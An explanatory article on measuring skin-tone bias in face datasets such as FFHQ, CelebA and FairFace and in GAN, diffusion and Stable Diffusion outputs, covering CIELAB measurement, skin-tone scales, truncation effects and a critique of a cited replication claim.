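# Skin-Tone Bias in Face Datasets and in Text-to-Image Outputs

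## The claim, the datasets and the kinds of image generator

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large stock of existing ones. If a generator is asked for a hundred pictures of a person, researchers can measure and tally the skin tones in the results. Skin-tone bias means that some tones appear far more often than others, or appear mainly with particular jobs, illnesses or circumstances. Collections of photographs can have the same bias. Some of the face datasets that computer-vision researchers use most contain mostly light, reddish skin, and it is natural to suspect that a generator picks up the skew from its training pictures. In both cases, researchers measure apparent skin colour, which is the colour of skin as it appears in the image, including the effects of light, camera and make-up.

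In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) study Stable Diffusion, a popular family of text-to-image models (T2Is), which produce images from written prompts. They treat it as established that, for people with no stigmatised identity, the skin-tone bias of human face datasets "is replicated when T2Is are trained on them", and they credit this finding to Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*. But the generators in that earlier study take no text, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that face datasets carry no information about stigma.

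The claim therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested, though it may still be true. The question is how far bias in the data explains the skin tones that text-to-image systems produce, both when the prompt names a stigmatised identity and when it does not.

### Three kinds of generator

An unconditional face generator takes no prompt and produces faces resembling those in its training set, which is typically a single collection of tens of thousands of portraits. A researcher can therefore measure skin tone in every training face and in several thousand generated faces, then compare the two distributions.

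Many of these generators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. One, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, scores real photographs and generated images for how likely each is to be real. After every batch, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to separate the two better and the generator to raise its images' scores. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), which introduced the StyleGAN family, used lists of 512 numbers and ran the training for 25 million images. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and each new list of random numbers produces a new face.

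This procedure pushes towards copying the proportions of the training set. If three training faces in ten have dark skin and the generator produces only light ones, the discriminator can learn that a dark face is always real, and the generator comes under pressure to produce some. The pressure is imperfect, though. Karras and colleagues point out that a generator is likely to have difficulty with the kinds of image that are rare in its training data. They also describe a common way of steering clear of such regions, the truncation trick:

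w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the network's internal code for a face, w̄ is the average code, and ψ is a number below 1. Setting ψ to 0.7 keeps 70 per cent of each face's difference from the average, and setting it to 0 gives the same average face every time. Lowering ψ tends to improve image quality but removes some variation, even though the training data have not changed.

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. The training procedure takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

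x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t determines how much noise is mixed into the photograph. As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from close to 1, where the photograph is nearly intact, to close to 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time until a face appears. Because the starting image is only noise, the network's early predictions have to be based on what faces in the training data were generally like.

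Most current text-to-image models of the Stable Diffusion type add text as an input to this process. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network uses at every step. In training, the text is the photograph's caption, so the network learns which sorts of picture go with which words. When generating an image, many systems run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and then amplify the difference the prompt makes. More amplification makes images match the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied.

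Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained separately to place images and texts in a shared numerical space, with pictures close to captions that fit them. Version 2.1 replaced it with OpenCLIP, an open counterpart, and Stable Diffusion XL uses both. OpenAI built CLIP's training corpus of about 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that matched roughly 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs for each, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI never released that corpus, so outsiders cannot inspect some of the data that shaped how Stable Diffusion v1.5 represents the word "person".

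The last kind of generator is the fine-tuned text-to-image model. Researchers continue training a finished model on a small set of faces they have chosen, which lets them vary skin tone deliberately. The effects of the earlier training remain in the network. If the output shifts after fine-tuning, the experiment proves that data can change the skin tones such a model produces, but it does not show how much of the original skew came from the original data.

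### Where the pictures come from

Liu, Luo and colleagues assembled CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train software that recognises facial attributes (*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, 2014). They hired a labelling company to mark each image for forty attributes, including eyeglasses, a pointy nose and pale skin. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Because these are professional photographs of famous people, they should not be expected to represent the general population. Skin-tone studies often use CelebAMask-HQ, a subset of 30,000 images that comes with outlines of the skin.

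Karras and colleagues made Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) to train face generators. They collected permissively licensed photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, aligned and cropped them automatically, and paid online workers to remove statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. The 70,000 remaining images vary more in age, ethnicity and image background than those in the high-resolution version of CelebA, but the researchers warn that the dataset inherits all the biases of Flickr.

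*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) was an attempt to represent race better than earlier face datasets. It also drew mainly on Flickr, but Kärkkäinen and Joo first labelled 7,125 random faces to estimate the racial make-up of the pictures from each country. They then adjusted how many images they took from each country, and stopped sampling the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. Three online workers judged the race, gender and age group of every face, and a label was kept if two agreed. The dataset has 108,501 images, roughly balanced over seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. It is mainly used to train classifiers, and several audits of text-to-image models have used a FairFace classifier to label the people in generated pictures.

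The University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* (CFD) contains photographs of volunteers taken to give psychologists standard faces for experiments. All wear identical grey T-shirts and were photographed under fixed lamps against a white background. The first release, in 2014, held 158 Black and White people; a 2015 update added 439 neutral portraits and extended the range to Asian and Latino faces. Thong and colleagues used these and a companion set of 142 Indian faces, for a total of 739. That is far too few to train a modern generator, but the controlled lighting makes the CFD useful as a benchmark.

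Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on LAION rather than on any of these datasets. LAION is both an organisation and the name of the web-scale datasets it publishes. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, released 400 million image-text pairs because no public dataset of that size existed. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, then built a successor of 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the description a web page supplies for screen readers and for when an image fails to load. They downloaded the images and discarded very short texts and very small files. They then used CLIP to score the similarity between each image and its text, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 (0.26 for other languages). This step removed about 90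 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) accordingly distinguishes the raw dataset from the filtered one. The distinction matters because a skew could come from the web or from the filter.

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, including a subset of images that an automatic scorer had rated as visually attractive. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using the dataset in deployed products without carefully studying the resulting models' biases. LAION has since released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in the original, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

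Unlike a face dataset, LAION contains images of armchairs, snow scenes and colour palettes as well as people, and the images of people are paired with whatever text a web page attached to them. Before saying that a text-to-image model replicates its training data, we have to decide which of those billions of images are relevant to the prompt. This problem doesn't arise for an unconditional generator, which takes no prompt.

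### Replication, amplification and homogenisation

Three words recur in this literature, and writers do not always keep them distinct. Take an invented training set of ten faces, with skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and call anything above 60 light:

75, 72, 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 50, 42, 31

Seven faces are light and three are dark. The average is 60, and the values span 44 points. A generator replicates this set if its output has about the same distribution, with roughly seven light faces in every ten and a similar spread. It amplifies the bias if its output is more skewed in the same direction, say nine light faces in ten.

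Homogenisation means a narrower range of tones than in the comparison set, whatever the average. Suppose the generator produces these ten faces:

57, 58, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 62, 63

The average is still 60, and the skew towards light skin by head count is gone, since only four faces now exceed the threshold. But the span has shrunk from 44 points to 6, and the darkest and lightest people no longer appear. A study that reports only the average, or only the share of light faces, would not show this narrowing.

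Claims of amplification also need a stated baseline. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, describe one study that compared generated images with the model's training data and another that compared them with real-world statistics. If the training data are more skewed than the real world, a model that reproduces them faithfully amplifies bias relative to the world but not relative to its training data. Wilson and colleagues instead use earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, and CFD, CelebA and FFHQ, as baselines, none of which is the corpus the model was trained on. From here on, amplification means amplification relative to the training data unless stated otherwise.

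### What "non-stigmatised" means

The stigma half of the claim rests on a list from social psychology of 93 socially devalued traits and conditions, which Pachankis, Hatzenbuehler and colleagues classified in *The Burden of Stigma on Health and Well-Being* (2018). They rated each on six dimensions, which *Understanding stigma consciousness* describes as how visible the stigma is, whether people see its origin as deliberate, how stable it seems over time, how much it disrupts social contact, how unappealing it looks and how dangerous it seems. The list includes schizophrenia, homelessness and a criminal record, but also old age, divorce, atheism, type 2 diabetes and work in a service industry. Seven entries are racial or ethnic identities, such as Black/African American, South Asian and multiracial, but White is not on the list.

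Wilson and colleagues turned each entry into a prompt of the form "a photo of a person who has psoriasis", with some fixed wording about lighting and background. Their "No Stigma" prompt is unmarked, meaning that it leaves out the identity but does not ask for a person free of stigma. Pachankis and colleagues observe that most people are stigmatised at some point, so the 70,000 portraits in FFHQ presumably include many people who are divorced, diabetic or atheist.

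Skin colour makes the difficulty worse because, as Wilson and colleagues say, dark skin is itself stigmatised. If an unmarked prompt produces a dark-skinned person, the picture already shows a stigmatised trait. If it produces almost no dark-skinned people, describing the result as a fact about "the non-stigmatised" assumes what it is supposed to show. The defensible contrast is between prompts that name a stigmatised identity and prompts that do not.

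The social background to this bias is colourism, which *Skin color and mental health in Peru* defines as differential treatment or discrimination based on skin tone. Studies in the United States have associated darker skin with lower income, harsher criminal sentences and higher mortality, according to *Colorism and Sexual Health*. In *Colorism and immigrant earnings in the United States, 2015–2024*, Hersch (2024) found that immigrants from countries where skin is darker earned substantially less, and that the penalty persisted after controls for race, ethnicity and many labour-market characteristics. Hersch assigned skin colour by country of origin, which is crude, but the penalty was similar to one found in 2003 data on individuals. Colourism also occurs within racial groups. Among Black and South Asian adolescents in Britain, colourism from people of their own group predicted low self-esteem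 more strongly than colourism from others, according to *Understandings and experiences of colourism*.

Studies need to measure skin tone separately from race, because race is a social classification that draws on ancestry, culture and several features of appearance, while skin tones vary widely within each group and overlap between groups. When Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin colour across the seven racial groups in their FairFace dataset, they could not use it to tell East Asian from White faces. They balanced FairFace by race, but a dataset with equal numbers from all seven groups can still contain far more light skin than dark.

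## Measuring skin tone in photographs, and what face datasets contain

To measure how many light-skinned and dark-skinned faces a dataset contains, researchers have to reduce each face to a label or a couple of numbers. This is difficult because a photographed face has no single colour. The forehead may shine, one cheek may be in shadow and a beard may cover the jaw. The same photograph can therefore count as light under one method and dark under another.

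### From pixels to lightness and hue

Thong and colleagues first isolate the skin with a mask that separates it from hair, eyes, clothing and background. The mask can come from a person or from a segmentation model, a network that assigns every pixel to a category.

They then convert each skin pixel from RGB, the usual format for digital images, into CIELAB, a colour space introduced in 1976. CIELAB has three coordinates. L* is perceptual lightness, from 0 to 100. The a* coordinate runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Equal steps in RGB do not look equally large to people, whereas the designers of CIELAB intended equal distances to look like equal differences. L* serves as the measure of tone, and the other two coordinates give the hue angle:

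h* = arctan(b*/a*)

Skin normally has positive a* and b*, so its hue angle lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow).

Next, a clustering algorithm sorts the skin pixels into five groups of similar colour and represents each group by its most common L* and h* values. Thong and colleagues discard the two darkest groups, which tend to contain shadow and facial hair, and average the values of the three lightest, giving larger groups more weight. They took the idea of five groups from artists, who simplify a picture into a few bands of light and dark. They call a face light if its L* is above 60 and yellow if its h* is above 55°. Both thresholds come from Ly and colleagues' earlier guide to measuring skin colour.

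Here is an invented face, already sorted into its five groups:

| Part of the face | Share of skin pixels | L* | a* | b* | h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead and nose | 15% | 70 | 14 | 18 | 52.1° |
| Lit cheek | 30% | 64 | 16 | 19 | 49.9° |
| Chin | 20% | 58 | 17 | 20 | 49.6° |
| Shaded cheek | 25% | 46 | 16 | 18 | 48.4° |
| Stubble and deep shadow | 10% | 28 | 10 | 11 | 47.7° |

The three lightest groups cover 65 per cent of the skin, so the two scores are:

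L* = (15 × 70 + 30 × 64 + 20 × 58) / 65 = 63.5

h* = (15 × 52.1 + 30 × 49.9 + 20 × 49.6) / 65 = 50.3°

This face is light and red. If we averaged all five groups, L* would be 55.6 and the face would count as dark.

The choice of groups matters because later studies describe it differently. Wilson and colleagues say they follow the same method, but they describe averaging the three largest groups rather than the three lightest. For the invented face, that gives an L* of 56.4, which is dark. This may just be loose wording, but if they did average the largest groups, their generated faces would score darker than identical faces in the datasets they compare them with. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, skip the clustering and average every skin pixel, so shadows and stubble count in full. The same L* value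 therefore means something slightly different in each of these studies.

### The typology angle and the two scales

Many fairness studies have used an older measure, the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines lightness and yellowness in a single number:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin, and one common convention puts the boundary between light and dark at 28°. The invented face has an L* of 63.5 and an average b* of 19.1, which give an ITA of about 35°, so it is light on this measure too.

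Chardon and colleagues developed the individual typology angle (ITA) in 1991 to describe how Caucasian skin tans, and they acknowledged that leaving out a* was a limitation for other populations. Two faces with an L* of 62 and a b* of 18 both have an ITA of 34°, even if one has an a* of 10 and the other an a* of 18. Their hue angles (h*) are 61° and 45°, so the first is yellow and the second red. Thong and colleagues preferred plain L* partly because they wanted hue to add separate information, and ITA would be correlated with h* since both depend on b*.

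The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed the Fitzpatrick scale to classify skin by its response to ultraviolet light, not by its colour. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The original version had four types, all for Caucasian skin, and the types for brown and darker skin came later. Computer-vision researchers adopted the scale as a colour scale because it was familiar. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* summarises evidence that people, particularly those with darker skin, find it less inclusive than other skin-tone scales.

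*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the Monk Skin Tone scale as a response to these problems. The scale has ten steps and is meant to separate tone from racial categories. Ellis Monk designed it to cover the range of skin tones more fully, and raters choose the step that looks closest. Mucher and colleagues considered the scale for their audit but found the slight differences between its steps hard to distinguish when sampling colours from images.

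### People as raters

In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) checked the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales against a colorimeter, a hand-held sensor that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps and records the colour. More than 1,700 volunteers rated their own skin, and their measured lightness (L*) ran from about 30 to 70. One step on the Fitzpatrick scale corresponded to 14.7 points of L*, and one step on the Monk scale to 7.4, so the Monk scale is finer. But its lighter swatches poorly matched the measured skin of the people who chose them. Volunteers who saw the Monk scale on a white background also chose a swatch 0.7 steps lighter, on average, than those who saw it on grey.

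In a second experiment, about 1,500 people rated photographs of four Black and four White people, each taken with three different cameras. Faces in one camera's photographs were on average 21.7 points of L* darker than in another camera's photographs of the same people. Ratings on the Monk scale differed by the equivalent of only 2.4 points. The raters evidently adjusted for the darkness of a photograph, which a program that averages pixels cannot do.

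Raters also responded to race. After adjustment for measured skin colour, they rated the White people in the photographs 2.1 steps lighter on the Monk scale than the Black people, a difference equivalent to 17.6 points of L*. Raters of every racial group showed the same pattern. The estimate is based on eight faces, so the effect could be quite different in a larger set, but it is large enough to matter for any audit that relies on human ratings, because people rating a generated face may partly be recording the race they perceive.

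Raters also disagree. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a ten-page protocol, reference pictures and instructions to ignore race and lighting. On a subset of 1,000 people, two annotators chose the same Monk step only 38.8 per cent of the time, though they came within one step 88 per cent of the time. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) tried the Monk scale and a 36-step alternative with six annotators, who reached a valid consensus on fewer than 30 per cent of the images. Lu settled for six categories, from dark to pale. Human ratings can therefore support a claim that a dataset contains few dark-skinned people, but they are too inconsistent for claims that depend on telling Monk 4 from Monk 5.

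### Software as a rater

Lu used the resulting dataset to test five multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Lu asked each model to describe a person's skin tone in one word, then mapped the word to one of the six categories. The models were right between 40 and 49 per cent of the time. They tended to err towards lighter tones, especially for people in the middle of the range, but they also labelled many brown-skinned people dark.

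Of the 7,299 images in Lu's study, 5,509 came from an image generator, which Lu used to fill out the rarer categories. The mapping also accepted "White" and "Caucasian" as meaning light and "Black" as meaning dark, so a model could be marked correct for naming a race. The five models, which include Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, are now old. The study is a good reason to check a multimodal model against human labels before using it in an audit, but we can't infer from it how far a current model would err.

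The ITA did much worse than the models, with an accuracy of 24.8 per cent. This is partly because Lu's annotators labelled true skin tone, the tone a person would have without the influence of lighting and camera, and Lu deliberately chose pictures with varied lighting. The ITA is a formula applied to pixels, so it measures apparent colour and fails where that differs from true skin tone. It did better in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021), which compared ITA categories with human consensus on colour-corrected photographs of African-American men. The two matched for about 55 per cent of images and were within one step of each other for at least 96 per cent.

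A classifier trained for the task can also outperform the general models. Lu's classifier scored 74.2 per cent on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 30.6 per cent on a dermatology collection with somewhat different categories. Matias and colleagues show that such figures can be inflated when photographs of the same person appear in both the training and the test set, because a network can then match the person to the label. Their classifier, SkinToneNet, scored 90.5 per cent under that arrangement and 35.6 per cent on people it had never seen. When they kept each person's photographs in the same set from the start, it scored 44.9 per cent, with about 90 per cent of its answers within one step, which is roughly how well their annotators agreed with one another.

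### How different two colours look

To study homogenisation, researchers need to know how far apart two skin colours are. The colour difference, ΔE, is the distance between them in CIELAB. In its simplest form:

ΔE = √((L₂ − L₁)² + (a₂ − a₁)² + (b₂ − b₁)²)

If one colour has L*, a* and b* values of 63, 16 and 19, and another has 60, 14 and 21, the differences are 3, 2 and 2, so ΔE is √17, or about 4.1. Wilson and colleagues use CIEDE2000, a later and more complicated version that tracks human perception better. Both formulas measure the difference between two colours, but their values are not interchangeable.

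Wilson and colleagues treat colours with a ΔE below 5 as very similar or indistinguishable, a threshold taken from Gornitsky and colleagues' work on matching skin colour for face transplants. Other sources use much lower thresholds. *Dermoscopy and skin imaging light sources* gives 1 as the smallest noticeable difference. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) gives a threshold of about 2.6 for pairs of clinical photographs, and *True to Tone?* (2026) describes differences between 2 and 10 as perceptible at a glance. The two colours above would be nearly indistinguishable under Wilson and colleagues' threshold but plainly different under the *True to Tone?* range.

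Cook and colleagues found that the left and right sides of a person's face differed by an average ΔE of 3.5, using the simple formula. This suggests that a ΔE below the threshold of 5 is about the variation one might find on a single face, even if an attentive viewer could see it.

Wilson and colleagues apply the threshold to the distance between each image and the average colour for its prompt, not to the distance between pairs of images. Two faces that each lie 4.9 from the average, on opposite sides, can be nearly 10 apart. An average ΔE below 5 therefore indicates a narrow range of colours, but it doesn't mean that viewers couldn't tell the faces apart.

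### Lighting, cameras and the search for skin

Thong and colleagues tested their method on portraits that a neural network had relit from different directions and at different strengths. L* differed from its value in the original picture by up to 6 points, while h* stayed stable. Relighting alone could therefore change a face's classification from dark to light if its L* was 57, or from light to dark if it was 63.

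The test shows only that h* is stable when the direction and intensity of the light change. A coloured lamp changes a* and b* directly. Lu gives the example of a woman under strong red light, whose skin pixels are mostly red although a small unlit area of her face suggests she is pale. Thong and colleagues list colour casts, make-up and flushing among the things that alter apparent colour in CelebAMask-HQ.

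Cameras can have a much larger effect than relighting. The 21.7-point gap between two of Cook and colleagues' cameras is more than half the range of lightness they measured in human skin. In a web collection, nobody knows which cameras took the pictures or how people edited them. If exposure varied at random, the errors would partly cancel in a large average, though they would still widen the spread of measurements. They would not cancel if photographers systematically brightened some kinds of face.

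The segmentation model is a less visible source of error. Thong and colleagues found the skin in the Chicago Face Database with a model trained on CelebAMask-HQ, and the FFHQ masks they used also came from a model trained on that dataset. Wilson and colleagues and Mucher and colleagues also used segmenters trained on CelebA-derived faces. The training images for all these tools were therefore mostly of light-skinned celebrities. Wilson and colleagues discard any image if the model finds skin in less than 10 per cent of it. If the model misses dark skin more often than light skin, this rule will disproportionately exclude dark-skinned people. None of the three studies reports how accurate its segmenter is for different skin tones, so we do not know whether this happens. Wilson and colleagues do warn that theirs may work less well on generated pictures than on photographs.

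### What the face datasets contain

Thong and colleagues applied their method to CelebAMask-HQ and FFHQ:

| Apparent skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 46.95% | 52.82% |
| Light and yellow | 27.48% | 13.44% |
| Dark and red | 19.28% | 29.06% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.29% | 4.68% |
| All light | 74.43% | 66.26% |
| All red | 66.23% | 81.87% |

Most faces in both collections have skin that is light and more red than yellow. Skin tends to be lighter in the celebrity portraits and redder in the Flickr photographs (FFHQ). Dark, yellowish skin is the rarest combination in both. A study that measured only lightness would have rated FFHQ as the more balanced of the two and missed that more than four-fifths of its faces fall on the red side.

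Matias and colleagues used SkinToneNet to estimate Monk steps in several well-known datasets, including CelebA and VGGFace2, a collection for training face-recognition software. They found a general skew towards lighter tones and no significant presence of Monk steps 6 to 10 in any of the datasets. The lightest step was also scarce. Even FairFace, which Kärkkäinen and Joo had balanced by race, reliably covered only steps 3 to 5. SkinToneNet had trained on some images from CelebA and FairFace, but none from VGGFace2, so the audit was not wholly independent for the first two. The classifier often misses by one step, which makes the exact shares uncertain, but errors of that size could not hide a large group of people at steps 8 to 10.

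Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, counted perceived race instead. They drew 1,000 random images from FFHQ and asked online workers to classify each person. The workers classified 69 per cent as white, 4 per cent as Black and 27 per cent as neither. Given the sample size, the Black share of the full dataset is probably between 3 and 5 per cent. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on 1,000 FairFace images, and the workers agreed with the existing labels 76 per cent of the time. They confused Black and white faces with each other less often than they confused other groups.

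FFHQ's dark category almost certainly includes many people whom viewers perceive as white, some of them tanned and others photographed in poor light. The colour measurements put a third of FFHQ in this category, which covers faces with an L* of 60 or below, but in this count Black people and the "neither" group together make up only 31 per cent of the images. Many people in the "neither" group must also be light. In the Chicago Face Database, for instance, Latino and White volunteers have about the same skin tone.

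### What the threshold hides

A single cutoff at an L* of 60 puts faces with L* values of 59 and 25 in the same dark category. A dataset could therefore have a third of its faces in that category and still contain hardly anyone with very dark skin. The Monk-scale audit suggests that this is roughly true of the common face datasets.

Many faces also lie close to the threshold. According to Wilson and colleagues' figures, lightness in CelebAMask-HQ has a mean of 65.86 and a standard deviation of 10.74. Thong and colleagues' histograms look roughly bell-shaped, and if the distribution were exactly normal, about 37 per cent of faces would lie within 6 points of the threshold. A lighting change as large as the one they tested could move many of those faces into the other category. Differences of a point or two between a dataset and a generator's output therefore deserve little weight unless the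 measurement conditions are the same.

The controlled photographs in the Chicago Face Database give some idea of how much of the variation in web pictures comes from the people and how much from the photography. The database's volunteers are deliberately varied: 197 are Black, 183 White, 142 Indian, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. Yet Wilson and colleagues' figures imply that its spread in hue is only about a third to two-fifths of that in CelebAMask-HQ and FFHQ. Fixed lamps and a single background, which Thong and colleagues also cite, are a better explanation than the database's small size, which Wilson and colleagues suggest may be the reason. A standard deviation does not shrink systematically because a sample has 739 faces instead of 70,000. Much of the range of hue in the web collections therefore comes from light, cameras, make-up and editing.

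Apparent colour is the appropriate measure for testing whether a generator reproduces its training set, because the generator learns from pixels. To find out which people a dataset includes, researchers would need measurements or reports from the people themselves, which collections gathered from the web do not have.

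## Experiments that train face generators on known datasets

The replication finding that Wilson and colleagues cite comes from one paragraph and one table in Thong and colleagues' paper on measuring skin colour. After measuring skin colour in FFHQ, Thong and colleagues generated 10,000 faces with each of two models trained on that dataset and measured those too. The models were StyleGAN3, a GAN, and P2, a diffusion model. P2's training procedure, described in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022), gives more weight to the noise levels at which the network learns the main visual content of a picture.

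| Apparent skin colour | FFHQ | StyleGAN3 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 52.82% | 53.05% | 53.29% |
| Light and yellow | 13.44% | 13.46% | 12.01% |
| Dark and red | 29.06% | 28.71% | 30.08% |
| Dark and yellow | 4.68% | 4.78% | 4.62% |
| All light | 66.26% | 66.51% | 65.30% |
| All red | 81.87% | 81.76% | 83.37% |

Some difference between a dataset and a sample of 10,000 generated faces will arise by chance. For a share p in a sample of n faces, the 95 per cent margin is:

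1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is about 0.9 percentage points for the share of light faces and 0.75 for the share of red ones. StyleGAN3's shares differ from FFHQ's by much less than these margins, so its output is indistinguishable from FFHQ on these two measures.

Thong and colleagues describe P2 as slightly amplifying the bias, which is true of hue but not of lightness. The share of red faces rises by 1.5 points, twice the margin, but the share of light faces falls by 0.96 points, which is barely outside the margin. Most of the change comes from light, yellowish faces, which lose 1.43 points, while dark, reddish faces gain 1.02. Light, reddish faces, the group that dominates FFHQ, gain only 0.47 points, which could easily be chance.

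### How the result came to be about text-to-image models

Both models are unconditional, and neither FFHQ nor the generated faces had labels for stigmatised identities, so the experiment has no group of faces known to be non-stigmatised.

In their review of earlier work, Wilson and colleagues say that "generative models" reproduce the biases of the datasets, which is accurate except that the two generators had trained on only one dataset, FFHQ. In their discussion, they make the broader claim that data bias is replicated for people without a stigma but may be amplified for people with one, because training examples are scarce. They present only the amplification as uncertain, but the experiment they cite could not have established the replication either, because it never separated the two groups.

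The broader claim is somewhat plausible. A text-to-image model trained only on FFHQ, with every picture captioned "a photo of a person", would behave much like an unconditional model because the captions would carry no information. Stable Diffusion, however, was trained on a different dataset with varied captions.

### Changing the racial mix on purpose

Changing the training data and checking whether the output changes with it is a better test of cause than finding a match between one dataset and two generators. Maluleke and colleagues did this with perceived race. They drew three training sets of 12,000 faces from FairFace, with 80, 50 and 20 per cent Black faces and the rest white. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 adapted to smaller datasets, on each set at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. Online workers then judged the race of 1,000 generated faces from each model.

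| Black share in training | Black share in output |
|---|---|
| 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |

The outputs of all three FairFace models match their training sets within the margin of error. So does the output of a model trained on FFHQ. Black faces made up 5.7 per cent (±1.7 points) of the Black and white faces it generated, compared with about 5.5 per cent in the dataset. When the Black share of the training set rose by 60 points, the Black share of the output rose by 57.7 points. The three FairFace models had the same architecture and number of training images, so the racial mix of the data is the obvious explanation for the difference in their outputs.

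The margins of error allow for a shift of two or three points, and the way the percentages were calculated adds further uncertainty. They exclude faces that the workers called neither Black nor white, or could not classify. Such faces made up about a third of the 3,000 that the three models generated, even though every training image was labelled Black or white. Many of the faces that nobody could classify were among the worst in quality. If the models rendered one group badly more often than the other, the exclusions would hide some of the imbalance. In the 50/50 experiment, for example, if 60 per cent of the excluded faces had been failed attempts at Black faces, the true Black share would have been about 54 per cent rather than 51, still fairly close to the 50 per cent in the training data.

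### Truncation

The result holds only without the truncation trick, which pulls every face towards the average. A truncation setting of 1 leaves faces unchanged, and 0.5 halves each face's distance from the average.

Maluleke and colleagues found that the share of Black faces generated by their FFHQ model fell from 4 per cent without truncation to 0 per cent at a truncation setting of 0.5, while the share of white faces rose. They then used an automatic race classifier, which agreed with the existing labels 84 per cent of the time, to examine eleven settings from 1 down to 0. For each unbalanced dataset, the majority's share of generated faces grew as truncation increased. When the training set was 80 per cent Black, truncation produced a still larger Black majority. Truncation therefore favours faces close to the average, which the majority influences most, and has no built-in preference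 for white faces.

The same should apply to skin tone, though Maluleke and colleagues did not measure it. Suppose lightness in FFHQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, the figure Wilson and colleagues give. For 66 per cent of faces to exceed the threshold of 60, the average L* must be about 65. Suppose also that truncation shrinks differences in lightness in the same proportion as differences in the code. At 0.5, a face with an L* of 56 would become 65 + 0.5 × (56 − 65) = 60.5, so a dark face would now count as light. A face at 30 would become 47.5 and still count as dark, but very dark skin would disappear. The share of light faces would rise from 66 to about 80 per cent and the range of tones would halve, so truncation would cause both amplification and homogenisation with no change to the training data.

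Thong and colleagues do not report their truncation setting, but they probably used little or no truncation. On the same assumptions, a setting of 0.7 would have given about 73 per cent light faces and 90 per cent red ones, while StyleGAN3's actual shares were 66.51 and 81.76 per cent. Faces shown in demonstrations may well come from a narrower range. Workers who compared pairs of images judged the face truncated at 0.5 more realistic 58.7 per cent of the time, which gives developers a reason to use truncation.

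### Diffusion models that drift towards white faces

Perera and Patel (2023) obtained a very different result in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*. They trained a diffusion model on all the Black and White faces in FairFace's training data, 28,760 images of which 57.47 per cent were White. They then generated the same number of faces and ran a race classifier on them, which labelled 66 per cent as White, 8.5 points more than in the training data. With this many images, chance accounts for little more than half a point of the difference.

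Part of the rise could be an error in the labels, because the training share comes from human annotators and the output share from the classifier. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. Adapted to this case, it is:

p̂ = p × α_W + (1 − p) × (1 − α_B)

Here p is the true White share, p̂ is the classifier's estimate of it, and α_W and α_B are the classifier's accuracy on White and Black faces. Perera and Patel's classifier was 97 per cent accurate on photographs. If it were equally accurate on both groups, it would estimate a true White share of 57.47 per cent as 57.0 per cent. Equal error rates pull the estimate towards 50 per cent, so they would conceal amplification.

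Errors in one direction are a greater concern. If the classifier's only mistake was to label Black faces as White, and the test photographs had the same racial mix as the training set, it would mislabel about 7 per cent of Black faces and give a White share of 60.5 per cent. To give 66 per cent, it would have to mislabel a fifth of the generated Black faces and no White ones. Perera and Patel say its errors on photographs did not favour either group.

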